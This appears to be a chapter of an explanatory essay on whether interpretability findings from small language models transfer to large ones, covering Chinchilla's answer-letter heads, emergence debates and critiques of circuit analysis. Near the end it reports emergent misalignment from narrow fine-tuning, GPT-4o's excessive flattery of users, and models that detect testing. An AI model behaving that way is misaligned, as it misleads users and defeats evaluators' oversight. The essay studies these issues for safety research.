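To find out what the correct letter heads attend to, the researchers reduced the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions, which did not harm performance on ordinary questions. The keys for the labels A, B, C and D then lay at the corners of a tetrahedron. Tetrahedra also appeared in the toy models of superposition, but here the shape may have a simpler cause, because any four points that are equally far apart form one.

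The researchers guessed that the three dimensions represent an option's place in the list, such as "second item". If so, the same dimensions should work with other labels. They altered the prompts to test this:

| Change to the prompt | Result with the simplified heads |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons between the options instead of line breaks | No significant difference |
| No introductory sentence | No significant difference |
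| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P | A third to a half of the performance recovered, as measured by loss |
| The numbers 1 to 4 as labels | Chinchilla itself did the task badly, and the heads did not seem to contribute |

The heads therefore seem to use both an option's place in the list and the identity of the letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues summarised how the heads work in a few lines of code, with steps such as "get item numbers". They cautioned that these names are only approximately right, and that the code leaves out details that probably matter for predicting what the heads do with unusual labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

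The untidiness may not be due to Chinchilla's size. The study had no tidier account of the same task in a small model to compare with, and the first account of induction heads in a two-layer model also turned out to be too simple. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, a post introducing the paper he had co-written, Nanda guessed that such features are messy at every size. The Chinchilla analysis had taken many months of manual work, and he became slightly more optimistic about working on small models, where experiments give results much faster.

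Small models did not show the behaviour, but researchers had used them to develop the methods for studying it. Calculating direct contributions, patching activations and inspecting attention patterns all worked on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, though the engineering was laborious. Researchers who studied only models of this size would have had to develop these methods through slow, expensive experiments.

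### The same ability in smaller models

Answering multiple-choice questions turned out not to require a model as large as Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. Lieberum and colleagues had suspected this. They thought the smaller models failed because such questions are rare in training text, not because the task is inherently hard for a network.

A year later, *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) studied the task in models from three other families, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each model was tested with the correct answer in all four positions and with three sets of labels, so that a model that always chose A would score no better than guessing. The chosen models scored well above chance on MMLU and two other sets of questions. One of these sets only required a model to find a colour given in the prompt, much like the questions about "concent".

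Their findings partly agree with the Chinchilla study. A few middle layers, mainly through their attention heads, determined which letter the model chose, and a small number of later heads raised that letter's score. When the labels were unusual letters such as Q, Z, R and X, two of the models sometimes gave high scores to A, B, C and D first and switched to the actual labels only in late layers. So the usual letters have a special role in these models too, and researchers can study this in a model with about one forty-seventh of Chinchilla's parameters.

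According to *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a later study from 2025 argues that a model may identify the answer's position in the list and then look up the symbol at that position. This argument does not establish that Chinchilla and the smaller models use the same circuit.

### "More Is Different"

A more general objection to explaining systems through small parts predates language models. The physicist Philip Anderson made it famous in his essay "More Is Different" (1972). In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) summarise the essay as arguing that as a system becomes more complex, it may acquire new properties that nobody could predict, even with precise knowledge of its microscopic details.

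Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, base their definition of emergence on Anderson's essay. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

Anderson's idea of emergence is about how parts combine into a whole, while the definition used for language models compares separate models, so it is about whether findings from one transfer to another. An ability can be emergent in the second sense and still be explainable from the model's parts. The Chinchilla circuit is a partial example, since the smaller models could not answer the multiple-choice questions, but researchers could partly explain how the large model chose an answer letter by studying its attention heads.

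### Should researchers start from the top?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott apply the general objection to interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe neural networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak, non-linear connections. Scientists usually begin studying such systems with their large-scale properties. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and psychologists rarely explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott want AI researchers to work from the top down as well.

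The weather analogy supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. Forecasters ignore individual molecules and use computer models that divide the atmosphere into blocks and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. The equations in these models express the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, and physicists can use the behaviour of molecules to explain why the equations hold. Forecasters can safely ignore molecules because other people have studied them and know what can be left out.

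This works for air largely because of averaging. The random variation in an average of N independent quantities shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. A cubic centimetre of air holds about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ molecules, so its pressure varies by less than one part in a billion. With 100 molecules, it would vary by about 10 per cent. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay that is also sceptical of studying circuits, quotes ecologists who doubt that averaging works so well for most ecosystems. The overall mix of species in a forest may be predictable, but which tree fills a particular gap depends on local events.

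Nitrogen molecules are interchangeable, but swapping two neurons in a trained network without also swapping their connections would usually change what the network does. Networks' average loss still falls smoothly as they grow, and Wei and colleagues note that such curves span more than seven orders of magnitude. Researchers can fit a curve to small models and use it to forecast the loss of a large one, so this kind of finding transfers very well. But average loss doesn't determine the specific behaviours people want to know about, such as whether a model will deceive its users.

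Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and changes them to control a model. They write that researchers have used it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. This approach does not require finding a circuit, and the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that it can be useful. But it differs less from bottom-up work than they suggest, because many interpretability researchers also use "feature" to mean a pattern across many neurons. The two sides mostly disagree about whether to then look for the weights that produce the pattern.

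### Can a short explanation be complete?

The AI Frontiers essay also argues that any explanation of an advanced model short enough for a person to grasp must leave out the unusual cases, which are often where the dangers lie. The model's weights take up terabytes, and a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture how the model works, the model itself could probably be much smaller.

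The change of labels in Chinchilla is a good example. The explanation "find the nth item" is short and works on ordinary questions, but it fails to predict much of what happens when the labels are random letters. The argument is weaker against explanations of one behaviour at a time, which do not have to summarise the whole model in a paragraph, though researchers would still have to know which unusual cases they had left out.

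Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the Chinchilla study, the changeable neurons in BERT and the disappointing results of sparse autoencoders as evidence that interpretability has failed to deliver. They are right that the Chinchilla study took months and produced only a partial explanation. They also say that the parts it identified did worse after a slight change of format, but this depended on the change. Removing the introduction or the line breaks made no significant difference.

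*The limited upside of interpretability* argues that for some complex systems, the quickest way to find out what the system will do may be to run it. If this is true of advanced AI systems, even a detailed account of their circuits would not let anyone predict their actions.

A reader replied that researchers may not need such detailed predictions. Nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, a researcher might learn something important by finding that a model has a mechanism for detecting when it is being tested, even without being able to predict any particular sentence it will write. This seems right, and it suggests that low-level work can support high-level conclusions. But the argument still depends on someone being able to find the mechanism, and the reader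 conceded that the example was unrealistically optimistic.

### The reply from biology

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a researcher at Stanford University, answers the general claim that interpretability is impossible, without naming Hendrycks and Hiscott. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and that biologists are not discouraged by the complexity of their subject.

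This is a good answer to anyone who thinks complexity alone rules out explanation. Biologists also study molecules, cells and whole animals, so their example supports working at several levels rather than one. But people did not design the mechanisms inside a network, so having built it helps less than it would with a bridge. Even complete access to the simulated chip did not prevent misleading results.

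Potts concedes an important point to the sceptics: in August 2025, he felt he still had no success story in AI safety to cite. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or fix it. If he had to judge a model's risks, he would rely on extensive adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests stop working.

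### How a score can create a jump

Whether researchers can use small models to predict what larger ones will do depends partly on how suddenly new abilities appear. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply. GPT-3 models began to do three-digit addition at 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models from three families with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than chance, while those with 70 to 280 billion did clearly better.

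Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many such jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Under a rule that gives credit only when all five are right, the expected score is:

accuracy ≈ p⁵

Now suppose that the average loss per token halves each time the model becomes ten times larger. The probability of a correct token is e^(−loss), which gives these made-up but typical results:

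| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Expected number of wrong tokens | All five tokens right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 2% |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the start, but the last column stays close to zero for the first two models and then rises steeply. On a 100-question test, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and the second might too. Someone who looked only at that score would conclude that small models had no ability.

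Multiple-choice scoring can also turn a small improvement into a jump. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 20 per cent and splits the rest evenly among three wrong ones, each wrong option gets about 27 per cent, so the model scores 0. If the correct option rises to 30 per cent, the others fall to about 23 per cent and the model scores 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 and related models. When they counted wrong digits in arithmetic instead of wrong answers, scores improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on whole answers. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also made image networks appear to improve suddenly by choosing a suitable score.

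### What remains after changing the score

Strict scoring does not explain everything. Wei and colleagues had already considered it, and had found that the loss on six tasks improved in small models even while accuracy stayed near chance. They thought the explanation was incomplete, partly because it could not be used to predict the size at which accuracy would rise. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer went further and said there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". A smooth curve does not settle that question, because an ability that grows gradually may still depend on interactions among many parts.

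The criticism does not seem to apply to Chinchilla's ability to choose a letter. On the questions about word fragments, the researchers also measured loss, which can reveal small improvements that accuracy misses. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters had a loss of about 1.39, the same as giving each letter an equal chance, so they had made no measurable progress. The researchers tested only three sizes, though, so it is unclear whether the ability appeared abruptly between 7 and 70 billion parameters or grew gradually over that range.

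Other curves that look smooth may hide sudden changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes cases in which training runs that differ only in their random starting values split into two groups, those that acquire an ability and those that don't. For example, if one run in ten acquires the ability at one size and nine in ten at a larger size, the average rises smoothly even though no single model has partly acquired it. A researcher who trains only one small model might therefore miss the ability by chance.

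For interpretability, a change in mechanism matters more than a jump in scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes calling an ability mechanistically emergent if large models produce it with a qualitatively different mechanism from small ones. *Architecture, Not Scale* reports a possible example in the Qwen2.5 family, where the circuits for recalling facts changed abruptly above a certain size and collapsed to a single bottleneck. If this is right, a small Qwen model would be a poor guide to how a large one recalls facts, even though both can do it.

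Sudden changes also occur in small models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several measures changed abruptly at the same time. The study used continuous measures to avoid the problem Schaeffer and colleagues identified. Small models may therefore be useful for studying how abrupt changes happen, even if they cannot show which changes will occur in a larger model.

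### Misalignment that grows with size

Emergent misalignment is a recent example that matters directly for safety. When researchers train a finished model further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws, the model begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. "Emergent" here means that the broader behaviour arises from narrow training, so the term leaves open whether small models show it too.

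How model size affects misalignment seems to depend on the training examples. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained 13 models on insecure code and found that larger ones generally became more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters hardly changed, while DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion, changed the most, by 3.74 points on the study's scale. The study also reports that other researchers, using bad medical examples, found misaligned answers about 42 per cent of the time in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0 to 9 per cent of the time in 8-billion-parameter models.

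Factors other than size also matter. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, which has not had the later training that makes a model an assistant, changed by 1.82 points, less than half as much as the finished version. One model with 20 billion parameters became less misaligned. The correlation also comes mainly from the few models above 200 billion parameters, and models from different companies differ in much more than size.

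Someone who trained a small model only on insecure code could easily conclude that emergent misalignment doesn't exist, but might find enough cases to study with medical examples. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) collected 1,344 answers from each of three models trained on medical, financial and sports examples, and 27 to 35 per cent were misaligned. Even at a rate of 9 per cent, 1,344 answers would include about 120 misaligned ones. Researchers could look for the mechanism in those, but they would have to check separately whether it also causes the much stronger effect in large models.

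Some research depends on a model's ability to describe its own processing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists "introspective interpretability", in which models interpret themselves, as one of six approaches in the field. Researchers could use a small model that produces fluent but baseless descriptions to test whether they can detect false reports. But they would need a model that can give accurate reports to study how those arise.

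### Does safety research need the largest models?

In 2023 Anthropic argued that some safety research needs frontier models, meaning the most capable models of the time. This is hard to dispute for a behaviour that no smaller model shows. Someone limited to the smaller Chinchilla models could not have found the correct letter heads, however good their methods. Schaeffer and colleagues note that if abilities really do appear without warning, a larger model might acquire a dangerous one that nobody had seen in earlier models.

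Behaviours that first appear in frontier models seldom need such large models for long. The model size needed to answer multiple-choice questions by letter fell from 70 billion parameters to 1.5 billion in about a year. Wei and colleagues give older examples. One method of training models to follow instructions at first helped only those with about 68 billion parameters or more, but other researchers soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. On 14 tasks, a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Better data and training can lower the model size an ability requires, and Wei and colleagues consider this important because it lets more people study such abilities.

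Nanda works on small models because researchers can develop a method on them quickly and then try it on a large model, as happened with Chinchilla. They still need access to large models to find new behaviours and check results, but much less than if they did all the work on large models.

Studying the smallest model that shows a behaviour works least well for new dangers. Researchers can't look for that model until someone has noticed the behaviour in a larger one, and by then the larger model may already be in use.
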